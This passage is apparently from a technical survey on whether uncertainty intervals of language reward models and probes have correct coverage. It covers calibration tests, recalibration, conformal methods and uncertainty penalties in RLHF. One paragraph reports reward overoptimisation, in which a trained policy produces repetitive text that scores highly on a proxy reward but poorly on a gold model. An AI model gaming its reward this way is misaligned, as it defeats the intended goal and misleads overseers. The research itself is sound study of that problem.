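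Shortening the sampling runs saves little computation when the sampler needs a long warm-up. Modrák and colleagues describe a variant of SBC by Gandy and Scott that needs only a short stretch of each chain, but they point out that many samplers must first go through a warm-up phase, which takes as much computation as before. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) start several chains from separately trained networks and use a sampler that is up to ten times faster than earlier ones. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, so even removing the sampling phase entirely would save only a sixth of the steps.

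Published coverage figures for Bayesian neural networks often measure the share of held-out outcomes that fall inside prediction intervals, not coverage of known parameters. *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (2022) points out that this usual figure ignores how the intervals would change with new training data. It is even less informative for preference data. A label has only two possible values, so a prediction interval for it contains one or both of them and reveals almost nothing about the width of the interval for the contrast. Recent work such as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* does measure coverage against known parameters, but they belong to a simulator and are not a network's weights or rewards. There seem to be no published SBC results for the full set of weights in a language reward model.

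A few full refits would be a reasonable start. Twenty refits of the 7-billion-parameter model described above would take about 36 GPU-hours and probably reveal intervals that are half as wide as they should be.

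## Calibration measured on language reward models and probes

Researchers have often checked whether the predicted probabilities of reward models and probes match the labels, but they have far less often studied coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value. A brief search found no studies that report the coverage of credible intervals for a learned reward or a probe's output. The closest result is a simulation by Liu, Lu and Sun, in which confidence intervals for a reward model with three weights had close to nominal coverage. However, confidence intervals involve no prior or posterior, and a real reward head has thousands of weights. Several other evaluations had almost everything needed to compute coverage but measured something else.

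### A labeller with known preferences

Estimating the true contrast for one evenly matched pair with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 human labels, and a coverage test needs many pairs, so human labelling is expensive. A researcher can instead use a stronger reward model as the labeller, one that is larger or was trained on more comparisons than the model under test.

1. Compute the labeller's reward for every response in the training and test sets.
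2. For each training pair, draw a label in which the first response wins with probability σ(c), where c is the labeller's contrast.
3. Fit the reward model under test to these labels, and compute its 95% interval for the contrast of each test pair.
4. Count how many intervals contain the labeller's contrast.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new labels.

This measures fixed-truth coverage, because the labeller's rewards stay the same throughout. Step 5 matters because intervals from one fit share training labels, so they tend to miss together.

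Unlike simulation-based calibration (SBC) on a linear head, this design can also reveal errors from the frozen layers, because the labeller's rewards may depend on features that the fitted model lacks. To tell these errors apart from a posterior of the wrong width, the researcher can refit the model on the labeller's exact probabilities instead of the sampled labels. The refitted model's contrasts are roughly what the model would learn from unlimited labels on those pairs. If the intervals cover these contrasts but miss the labeller's, the widths are about right and the model is too limited to reproduce the labeller.

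The labels in step 2 have to be random, because there is no finite contrast to cover if the response with the higher reward always wins. Many reward models also produce contrasts so large that even random labels would almost always agree with the labeller's ranking. Dividing all the labeller's rewards by a constant lowers the agreement rate to a realistic level. The true contrasts are then computed from the divided rewards.

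### Ensemble disagreement and actual error

Gleave and Irving (2022) used an early version of this design in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned language models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 92,858 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They then tested the models on unfamiliar text, using 2,284 human comparisons of news summaries. Each ensemble member started from the same pretrained network with a new random final layer, and trained on its own random half of the training data, with every comparison in that half counted twice.

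The predicted preferences matched human choices well, and the match improved with larger models and more data. The ensemble's disagreement was much less useful. Gleave and Irving trained the 417-million-parameter model on 4,096 comparisons selected for the most disagreement, and it was not significantly more accurate than when the comparisons were selected at random.

Gleave and Irving then trained an "oracle" labeller on the full set of human comparisons, drew labels from its predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on a subset of the data with those labels. For each test pair, they compared the variance of the members' predicted preferences with the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between variance and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, the highest value in any of the experiments. They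 concluded that the uncertainty estimates were poor, and suspected that sharing a pretrained network made the members too similar.

A correlation of 0.36 is compatible with accurate intervals if uncertainty varies little between pairs. Suppose a posterior is exactly right, and its standard deviation is 0.1 for half of the pairs and 0.2 for the other half. The rank correlation between the standard deviation and the size of the error is then only 0.35, since many pairs with a wide posterior have a small error by chance. With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.60. A correlation of 0.36 is equally compatible with intervals that are ten times too narrow, because dividing every standard deviation by ten doesn't change the ranks.

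It seems doubtful that an ensemble of thousands would be good enough, although Gleave and Irving suggest it might be, extrapolating from the rise between three and 42 members. A standard deviation estimated from three members has a typical error of about 50%, so some of the rise would occur even if every member were a perfect posterior draw. With 42 members the error is about 11%, and thousands more could remove only that remaining error.

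The experiment could have tested coverage directly, because the oracle's probabilities give the true contrast for every test pair and 42 members are enough for a 95% interval. Anyone repeating it with a current model would only need to add the count in step 4.

### What RewardUQ's bound error measures

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models so far. It covers the four methods described earlier: an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian linear head. Each gives a lower and an upper bound on the preference probability. To evaluate the bounds, *RewardUQ* introduces the expected bound calibration error. One sorts the test pairs into bins by their lower bound and computes

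bound error = Σ (share of pairs in bin) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0).

Upper bounds need no separate calculation, because every pair appears in both orders and the upper bound for one order is 1 minus the lower bound for the other.

The maximum with 0 means that a bound adds to the error only if it is on the wrong side of the observed frequency. A method that always returns the bounds 0 and 1 therefore has a bound error of zero, even though its intervals carry no information.

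Very narrow bounds can also score well. If a method has no uncertainty, both bounds equal the prediction, and the bound error is half the expected calibration error (ECE). This is because the gaps in the two orders of each pair are equal and opposite, and only the overestimates count. A model with an ECE of 0.02 would have a bound error of 0.01 with zero-width intervals.

Averaging within bins hides further misses. Take a group of pairs that all have a prediction of 0.7, where half of the true preferences are 0.6 and half are 0.8. Here are the results for four choices of bounds:

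| Lower and upper bound | Bound error | Share of true preferences inside the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.58 and 0.82 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0% |

So the bound error doesn't test coverage. *RewardUQ* also doesn't state how often its bounds should contain the truth, so there is no nominal rate to compare the error with.

The paper ranks methods by a different score, which depends on which predictions are confident. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two rewards don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of those that are confident. The score is

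CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident in 40 of its right predictions and 4 of its 20 wrong ones. Its confident predictions are right 91% of the time and the others 71%, so its confidence is informative. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36, or 0.37. If the developer shrinks every interval to a point, all 100 predictions become confident and the score rises to 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40. At this level of accuracy, making additional predictions confident raises the score whenever more than 70% of those predictions are right. A high rank is therefore poor evidence that the interval widths are correct.

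### RewardUQ's results

*RewardUQ* starts from two families of language models. The Qwen3 models are general-purpose and range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The experiments with the LoRA ensemble and dropout stop at 4 billion parameters because these methods take more computation. The main training set, UltraFeedback, has about 62,000 comparisons, and two others have 77,000 and 273,000. All the final tests use the RewardBench benchmark, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

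With Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across all settings, the bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model. For a model with an ECE of 0.08, zero-width bounds would have a bound error of 0.04, so an error below 0.01 shows that the bounds are wide enough to cover most of the average miscalibration. The bounds could still be far too wide, or miss the true preference for many individual pairs.

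The way settings were selected also contributed to the low reported errors. For each method and base model, the researchers discarded settings whose ECE exceeded 0.05 or whose bound error exceeded 0.01 on UltraFeedback's validation data, then chose the one with the highest ranking score. The procedure isn't circular, because the final test used different data, but the chosen settings had already done well on the same metrics. A developer who picks settings for accuracy alone should expect higher errors.

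The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better on Skywork than on plain Qwen3. On plain Qwen3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which also train the language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

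Skywork's advantage doesn't show that its intervals are more accurate. A posterior for a linear head on a Skywork model is based only on the 62,000 new comparisons. It leaves out information from the earlier 26 million pairs about the best weights, which tends to make the intervals too wide. It also leaves out any remaining uncertainty about the features those pairs shaped, which tends to make the intervals too narrow. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

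The known-truth design could use the same models. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model could label the UltraFeedback pairs, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could be trained on the labels. With a linear head, fitting a hundred sets of labels would take only a hundred logistic regressions.

### Accuracy reported as calibration

Cercola and colleagues describe the uncertainty from their Laplace approximation as calibrated, but their experiments on language models measure only accuracy. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a small language model, on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used PairRM, an existing model that compares responses, instead of human annotators. Their method uses the posterior to decide which pairs PairRM should compare, while the baseline picks pairs at random.

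With 1,400 comparisons, the best version of the method reached 0.597 accuracy on 500 unseen prompts, compared with 0.561 for the baseline. These are averages over three runs, and the difference is about 2.4 standard errors. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the figures were 0.635 and 0.549. The method's figures come from the best of five settings tried each time, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

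The settings differ in how much weight they give to pairs with a high posterior variance. In the larger experiment, the best setting gave that variance no weight, and the setting that relied on it entirely scored 0.587. Even the best setting used the posterior, because the method draws rewards from it to choose one response in each pair. But the method standardises the variances, so multiplying them all by ten would hardly change which pairs it ranks as most uncertain. Better accuracy is therefore evidence that the posterior helps to choose comparisons, but it is almost no evidence about whether the posterior's intervals have the right width.

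The training setup suggests that the posterior is too narrow. The researchers trained the last two layers of the reward model, which have about 6 million parameters, but applied the Laplace approximation only to the final head, which has about 512. The features therefore changed with every batch of labels, while the posterior treated them as known. Coverage would have been easy to compute if the labels had been sampled from PairRM's probabilities, because PairRM can score any pair.

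When a reward model's own uncertainty determines which pairs are labelled, each choice depends on earlier labels. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey of RLHF lists this adaptive data collection among the main difficulties for valid confidence intervals. An exact posterior needs no correction, because the choices depend only on labels already in the data and so add no information about the weights. Its coverage averaged over the prior stays at the nominal rate, but its coverage for a fixed true set of weights may not, and an approximate posterior guarantees neither kind of coverage. A coverage test should therefore rerun pair selection in every simulation rather than reuse the pairs chosen for the real labels.

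### Probes with and without a posterior

Studies of uncertainty in probes don't measure coverage either, although one came close to doing so. In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) put a posterior on the probe itself. Their method defines a distribution over classifiers that are linear in rescaled activations, then updates it with labelled examples. For each new input, it gives a distribution for the probability of a positive label, which separates uncertainty about the probe from randomness in the labels.

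They tested the method on image models with pictures of simple coloured shapes. They changed some positive labels to negative so that the true probability of a positive label was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The probe's average prediction correlated more strongly with these true values than the prediction of 100 ordinary linear probes trained on resampled data. The probe's uncertainty also distinguished familiar images from random noise about as well as the best specialised methods. The correlation concerns predicted probabilities, and the noise test shows only that uncertainty is higher for very strange inputs. They did not check coverage, which is how often the probe's intervals contained the true probability.

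There is reason to expect a shortfall, because Wang and colleagues count each label five times, using a "strength" setting of 5. Their prior for the label probability is Beta(0.1, 0.1), which favours values near 0 and 1. After one positive label, Bayes' rule gives Beta(1.1, 0.1) at that input, while a strength of 5 gives Beta(5.1, 0.1). The probability that a positive label is the less likely one is about 6% under the correct posterior and 0.1% under the strength-5 posterior. Counting labels several times also makes the cold posteriors described earlier too narrow.

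In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) build a probe from Bayesian linear models that predict the activations of each layer in a language model from those of the previous layer. They fit one set of these models to questions that the language model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong. A sparse logistic regression then uses the likelihoods of new activations under the two sets to predict whether an answer is correct.

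The evaluation used multiple-choice questions and four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. On Qwen3-8B, the method with a posterior had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.650 for the model's own probability for its answer. But a version without a posterior had an AUROC of 0.830, and using the raw activations gave 0.829.

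The near-identical scores are expected, because the regressions keep 16 directions of activation space and train on tens of thousands of examples, so uncertainty about the weights adds less than 0.1% to the variance of a prediction. Dakhmouche and colleagues also report the ECE of the final scores, which for Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.03, against 0.12 for the model's own probabilities. After a standard adjustment that maps scores to observed frequencies, the ECE was 0.027 for the final scores and 0.022 for the model's own probabilities. All of these numbers measure the output of the final classifier, not the posterior over the regression weights.

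Other probes have calibrated outputs without a posterior. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that act as judges by comparing two responses. A linear probe takes the judge's activations at the last token and predicts whether its verdict is correct. Training minimises the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one).

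The table shows the ECE for one judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The probe was trained on the first two data sets but not the last two. "Stated confidence" is the confidence the judge gives in words, and "repeated verdicts" is the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority.

| Test data | Stated confidence | Repeated verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with correct answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
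| Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

On RewardBench, the probe had a higher ECE than stated confidence for all six judges with a conventional architecture. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are right more often on this easier benchmark, so the probe's cautious predictions are too low, while the judges' stated confidence, which is usually too high, is nearly correct. Averaging over a posterior would not solve this, because it would make the probe's predictions even more cautious.

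Adding a posterior to such a probe would require rescaling the loss. Treating the sum of squared errors as a negative log-likelihood assumes normal noise with variance 0.5, but a label that is positive half the time has a variance of only 0.25. Where the data dominate the prior, the intervals would be 1.4 times too wide for such inputs and 2.4 times too wide for inputs whose labels are positive 90% of the time.

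### Why probes suit simulation-based calibration

Probes are probably the easiest place to start measuring coverage on language models. Each refit is a small logistic regression, as with a linear reward head. With 50 inputs to the probe and 5,000 labelled examples, a thousand refits should take a few minutes on one processor.

Freezing the network causes less trouble for a probe than for a reward model. A reward model's features are part of its estimate of what people want, so treating them as known leaves out some of the uncertainty in that estimate. A probe is meant to find out what can be read from a particular network's activations, which are known exactly.

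Except for the intercept b, the procedure is the same as for a linear reward head, with the log-odds on held-out inputs in place of contrasts. Many programs penalise only w, which amounts to a flat prior on b over all real numbers, and such a prior cannot be sampled. Giving b a wide normal prior in both the simulation and the refit solves this problem.

### When activations outnumber labels

Language models have thousands of activations per layer, while many probing data sets have only a few hundred examples. A probe with at least as many activations as examples can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The log loss then has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a perfect separator always reduces it, so only the prior keeps the weights finite.

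This may explain a result from Wang and colleagues. When half of the positive labels were flipped at random, the 100 resampled linear probes gave predictions close to 0 or 1 from as few as eight examples, although the true probability was 0.5. With so few examples, each probe could probably fit its random labels exactly.

The Laplace approximation also works poorly when the data are separable. An example is a probe with one activation and no intercept. The activation is +1 for ten positive examples and −1 for ten negative ones, so every example supports a positive weight. For three prior precisions λ, the table gives the peak of the posterior, the Laplace approximation's standard deviation, and the probability it assigns to a negative weight.

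| λ | Peak | Laplace standard deviation | Laplace probability of a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.59 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 0.0001 | 9.9 | 30 | 37% |

In all three cases, the exact posterior gives a negative weight a probability below 0.001%. With a weak prior, the curvature at the peak is tiny because the fitted probabilities are nearly 0 or 1. The symmetric Gaussian therefore spreads far into values that the labels rule out. A developer who took the last row literally would doubt the probe's direction, although all 20 examples agree on it.

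With many activations, the approximation can fail in the same way, and how badly it fails depends on the strength of the prior. Suppose the activation vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so that the log-odds for each training example depend almost entirely on its own label. If those log-odds have a prior standard deviation of 1, the nominal 95% Laplace interval covers the true value about 95% of the time. Coverage falls to about 80% when the prior standard deviation is 10, because after a positive label the interval extends well below zero and not far enough above it.

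Each training example informs only one direction of weight space, so 500 examples leave most of the 4,096 directions uninformed. A new input in a random direction would have about 88% of its squared length in those uninformed directions, and its interval would be nearly as wide as the prior's. Such intervals pass simulation-based calibration (SBC) easily, for the same reason that a method returning the prior does. Real activations are strongly correlated, so most new inputs overlap more with the training examples than a random direction would, but unusual inputs may not.

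One remedy is to replace the activations with their 50 or so leading principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Computing the components doesn't involve the labels, so the exact posterior keeps its coverage guarantee, and a few hundred examples can then narrow the intervals noticeably. However, the property of interest may lie outside those components. SBC can't detect that loss if the simulated truths depend only on the components given to the probe, so the tester should also simulate some truths from the full activations and measure how far coverage falls.

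## Correcting intervals, and their coverage for selected responses

If a check shows that intervals are too narrow, the developer should first look for a cause they can remove, such as weights missing from the Hessian. If the cause is the approximation itself and a better one would take too much computation, the developer can keep the approximation and adjust its intervals, using the same kind of simulation that exposed the error.

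### Learning a width factor from simulations

In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai and colleagues take the simulated data sets and approximate posteriors from ordinary simulation-based calibration (SBC) and find one factor by which to stretch all of these posteriors around their means. They then stretch the posterior for the real data by the same factor. Each factor applies to a single quantity, such as the contrast for one pair.

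They propose two ways to choose the factor for stretching the intervals. The first fixes a nominal rate, such as 95%, and searches a grid for the factor at which the stretched intervals contain the true value in that share of the simulations. The second uses the standard deviation of the z-scores (each error divided by the posterior standard deviation) as the factor. If the errors are typically three times as large as the posteriors imply, the factor is 3.

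The z-score method needs no search and is more stable. With 1,000 simulations and normally distributed errors, its factor has a typical error of about 2%, compared with 3% for the coverage method at the 95% level and 4% at the 99% level. But the z-score method gives the same factor for every nominal rate, which is wrong if the z-scores are far from normal.

Cai and colleagues first tested both methods on the one-measurement example. They divided the exact posterior's standard deviation by 3, so the right correction factor was 3. This division lowers the coverage of nominal 95% intervals to about 49%. The second test used the eight-schools model, a textbook example about the effects of coaching programmes on test scores. They approximated its posterior with automated variational inference and ran 1,000 simulations to correct the intervals for the average effect.

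| Nominal rate | Factor in the Gaussian test | Factor for eight schools |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| 90% | 2.98 | 2.41 |
| 80% | 3.07 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 3.17 | 2.46 |
| All rates, from z-scores | 3.08 | 2.48 |

After the correction, coverage was within three percentage points of the nominal rate in every case but one. The exception is the 90% intervals in the eight-schools test, for which the paper gives 98.7%. This must be a misprint, because the 95% intervals use the same factor, contain the 90% intervals, and have only 94.9% coverage.

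For comparison, Cai and colleagues also sampled the eight-schools posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The sampled posteriors were about twice as wide as the variational ones (the paper's sentence reverses the two), but the factor was near 2.5. It exceeded 2 because it corrects for both the width and the centre of the variational posteriors, which were shifted by an amount that varied between data sets and averaged roughly zero. If the correct standard deviation is twice the reported one, a factor of 2.48 implies that the shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.73 times the correct posterior standard deviation.

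Stretching an interval doesn't correct its centre, so coverage is right only on average across data sets. With these numbers, a nominal 95% interval would have 98.5% coverage for a data set with no shift and 82% for one with a shift of 1.5 times the correct standard deviation. Moving every posterior by the same amount wouldn't help, because the shifts average to zero. For reward contrasts, this is true of any fitting method that treats the two responses alike.

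A shift that depends on the data in a simple way is easier to remove. For the earlier method that put the posterior mean at a quarter of the measurement instead of half, regressing the true contrasts on the posterior means gives a slope of 2, so doubling every posterior mean removes the shift.

Interval widths can also be wrong by different amounts for different pairs. In the earlier two-weight example, ignoring correlations made the standard deviation 1.3 times too large for pairs like those in training and 2.2 times too small for untested pairs. Multiplying all the widths by 1.67, the z-score factor for an equal mix of the two, gives nominal 95% intervals almost 100% coverage for pairs like those in training and 86% for untested pairs. Separate factors for groups of pairs would work better, and the groups could be based on how much of the contrast's prior variance remains after training.

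### Simulating from the approximate posterior

Savitsky and Gershunskaya (2026), in *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation*, draw the simulated truths from the approximate posterior for the real data. They developed the method for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes monthly employment estimates for small combinations of industry and region. The bureau uses variational inference because full sampling can take too long for a monthly schedule.

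1. Fit the approximate posterior to the real data, which gives each parameter a mean m and a variance v.
2. Draw parameters from this posterior and simulate a new data set from each draw.
3. Refit the model to each new data set. Compute T, the new posterior mean minus the drawn value, divided by the new posterior standard deviation.
4. Let c be the standard deviation of T over all the refits, and multiply v by c. This multiplies the width of the interval by √c.

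A second version takes the ends of the interval from the percentiles of T, so it doesn't need the posterior to be normal. The guarantee of nominal coverage in large samples requires that the model is correct and that the algorithm's point estimates converge, though possibly with a constant bias. The table gives results from the 2024 preprint, all for nominal 50% intervals.

| Test | Original coverage | Stretched posterior | Percentiles of T |
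|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, 150 groups | 53.1% | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| Complex model, 166 groups | 62.5% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Employment survey, range over 12 months | 56.8–60.4% | 51.6–54.9% | 49.7–52.9% |

The original intervals were too wide, although Savitsky and Gershunskaya had expected variational inference to make them too narrow, as it did for the eight schools. In the survey test, they averaged the corrections over a year and applied the averages to newly simulated data for each month. The bureau would then need to run the refits only once a year, with at least 100 for each month's data. Results for 50% intervals are weak evidence about 95% intervals, which depend on the tails.

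There are two reasons to be cautious about using this method on a reward model. First, the steps in the preprint refit the model to the simulated data alone, under its original prior, which makes even an exact posterior look too wide, as an earlier section explained. (Cai and colleagues describe the posterior as replacing the prior in the refits too.) In the simple model, an exact posterior would have a c of about 0.87, so the method would shorten its intervals by 7%. It actually shortened the original intervals by 8%, and they happened to be about 7% too long. The good result in that test is therefore weak evidence that the method detects errors in the approximation.

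The second problem is the square root in step 4. Savitsky and Gershunskaya justify it by noting that the drawn parameters also come from a posterior with the wrong variance. But where the data dominate the prior, the size of the refit's error doesn't depend on the spread of the drawn values. If the reported standard deviations were a third of the correct ones, c would be 3 and the method would widen the intervals by a factor of only 1.7, so nominal 95% intervals would have 74% coverage. The correction was also too small for the complex model, where the first version shortened the intervals by 13% but nominal coverage required about 24%.

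Savitsky and Gershunskaya also tried simulating from the prior. This gave nominal coverage for the simple model but not for more complex ones, perhaps because the prior rarely produced data like the real data. For a linear reward head, choosing a realistic prior and using Cai and colleagues' method seems safer.

### Conformal prediction covers labels

Conformal prediction doesn't assume that the model is correct. The developer holds out n labelled examples and gives each a score that is high when the model fits the example badly, such as the negative log probability of the label. For 95% coverage, the prediction for a new example is the set of outcomes whose scores are no higher than a threshold. The threshold is the kth smallest held-out score, where k is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up, so with 999 examples it is the 950th smallest. If the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, this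 set contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time.

The guarantee covers outcomes, and in comparison data the outcome is a label, which reveals little about the uncertainty in the contrast. For example, if annotators choose the better response 70% of the time in every pair, every 95% prediction set has to include both responses, even when the model is exactly right.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply conformal prediction to numerical rewards. Their model predicts several quantiles of the reward for each response, and they use held-out rewards to set how many of the ranges between quantiles an interval includes. The interval is for an observed reward, including any noise from the rater, so unlimited training data would not shrink its width to zero.

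Their coverage guarantee also requires new responses to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. But Pan and colleagues use the intervals during reinforcement learning, which shifts the language model's responses toward higher reward. They also prove a stronger result, that coverage is approximately right for nearly every individual response, but only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. This convergence is hardest to achieve for responses unlike the training data.

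*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) converts a conformal prediction set for the label into a set for the reward contrast. The label set misses the label with probability at most γ. The method keeps every contrast under which a randomly drawn label would fall in the label set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the resulting set misses the true contrast with probability at most α.

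With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the required probability is 0.8. If the prediction names only the first response, the set contains every contrast above ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the prediction includes both responses, the set contains every possible contrast. For a single pair, the set therefore never has two finite ends, and it has none at all for most pairs if annotators often disagree. (Rankings of several responses are more informative, and the method handles those too.)

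The guarantee for contrasts is also sensitive to misspecification. Let Δ be the average distance between the real preference probabilities and the Bradley-Terry ones. The bound on the miss rate is α(1 + Δ/γ), so in this example a Δ of two percentage points raises the bound from 10% to 20%.

In a simulation the true parameters are known, so conformal prediction can produce intervals for them directly. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) does this for variational posteriors. For a reward head, a developer could run 199 refits, compute the absolute z-score in each, and use the 190th smallest in place of 1.96. This is almost the same as the coverage method of Cai and colleagues, but it adds a small allowance for the finite number of refits, which guarantees coverage of at least 95%, averaged over the prior.

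### Which uses need correct widths

In a penalised reward r − k·s, where s is the posterior standard deviation, developers usually choose k by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best responses. This tuning compensates for an error that scales every s by the same factor. For example, if every s is half what it should be, doubling k restores the intended penalty.

Adjusting k can't correct for errors in the standard deviation that differ between responses. In the two-weight example, a familiar response might have an estimated advantage of 1.0 over a reference response, and an untested response 1.5. The correct standard deviations are 0.47 and 1.41, so with k = 1 the penalised values are 0.53 and 0.09, and the familiar response scores higher. The method that ignores correlations gives both a standard deviation of 0.63, so the untested response scores higher for every value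 of k.

| Use of the uncertainty | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Choosing which pairs annotators label next | The order of the widths |
| Penalty with a tuned k | The ratios between the widths |
| Penalty with a coefficient set by theory | The widths themselves |
| Accepting a response only if its interval excludes zero | Coverage, including for selected responses |

The third row describes a proposal in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. It assumes an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but is penalized for moving it away from the posterior. For a Gaussian posterior, the worst case is equivalent to replacing r with r − s²/(2β). The proposal sets β equal to the coefficient that keeps the language model close to its starting point, which leaves no separate coefficient to tune. With β = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the reduction in reward is 1.25. If the method reports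 half the correct standard deviation, the reduction is only 0.31. The paper suggests that a freely tuned coefficient may have been hiding such errors, and that calibration becomes essential without one.

Of the two common penalties, the one on the standard deviation separates responses less when the undetermined constant in rewards is uncertain, while the one on the variance is unaffected in this respect. Suppose all responses to a prompt share an uncertain offset with standard deviation 1, and two of them have additional independent uncertainties with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The offset adds the same amount to both variances, so a variance penalty with coefficient k still separates the responses by 0.08k. A standard-deviation penalty with the same coefficient separates them by only about 0.04k, instead of the 0.2k it would give without the offset. Penalising the uncertainty of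 the difference in reward between each response and a fixed reference response is better, because the offset cancels.

### What penalties have achieved

In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran an early test of penalties based on Laplace-LoRA. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label pairs of responses, and trained a 70-million-parameter "proxy" reward model on those labels. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model then wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues estimated the average gold reward of the response that the proxy ranks highest among n, for increasing values of n.

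As n grew, the proxy reward of the chosen response kept rising but its gold reward eventually fell, which is called overoptimisation. In an extreme example from reinforcement learning, a response that kept repeating phrases about quality and integrity had a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9. Penalising uncertainty considerably improved the gold reward at large n. Penalties on the standard deviation and on the variance worked about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. Averaging several proxies worked better than using a single unpenalised one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the average helped further.

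These results suggest that widths from Laplace-LoRA help identify overrated responses. They don't show that the intervals have the right coverage, because Yang and colleagues tried several values of k, and multiplying all the widths by one factor would only have changed which k was best. The appendices don't report coverage either. They extend the experiment to values of k up to 30, where penalizing the standard deviation does more harm than penalizing the variance. Yang and colleagues could have used the gold model as the labeller in the coverage test described earlier.

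Later work also depends mainly on the relative widths of the intervals. Banerjee and colleagues restrict how far training can raise or lower the probability of responses with uncertain rewards. In a simulated choice between three options, one of which had a very noisy reward estimate, optimising the estimates directly had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random. Taking the variances into account reduced this to 0.15%. The simulation used the correct variances, and their theorem assumes the variances are known. The theorem would still hold if every variance were wrong by the same factor, because its constraint scales with the smallest variance, but it would fail if the ratios between the variances were wrong.

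Ono and colleagues give less weight to responses that a small change to the reward head would move across their group's average. Their method doesn't use intervals. The cutoff is a percentile within each batch, so only the relative distances matter.

The researchers measured how often a gold model preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rate was 60% with their method, 21% with ordinary training, and 6% with a variance penalty from an ensemble of three smaller reward models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 66% with their method and 67% with ordinary training. The ensemble result shows that an uncertainty penalty can do worse than no penalty, even though they tuned every method using the same gold model.

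### Coverage for the highest-scoring response

A developer who picks the response with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose reward the model has overestimated, and this affects the response's interval as well as its estimate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) lists the overoptimisation of best-of-n selection alongside the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high.

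Suppose the true rewards of 100 responses are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error with the same distribution. For a response picked at random, the interval of the estimate ± 1.96 has 95% coverage. For the response with the highest estimate, coverage is only about 60%. The highest estimate averages 3.55, and on average half of that is error. An interval centered on 3.55 runs from 1.59 to 5.51, but the true reward of the selected response averages 1.77, close to the lower end. One definition of the winner's curse in *Valuing Winners* (2026) is the selected option's estimate minus its true value, which also averages 1.77 here.

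The exact posterior interval avoids this problem. For an estimate x, the interval is x/2 ± 1.39, as in the one-measurement example. The choice of response depends only on the estimates, which the posterior already conditions on, so coverage is 95% for any number of responses.

| Number of responses | Coverage of estimate ± 1.96 for the winner | Coverage of the exact posterior interval |
|---|---|---|
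| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 86% | 95% |
| 100 | 60% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 95% |
| 12,500 | 14% | 95% |

A real reward model's errors on responses to the same prompt are correlated because they come from the same weights. Error that all the responses share can't affect which one is selected, so selection usually reduces coverage less than in the table.

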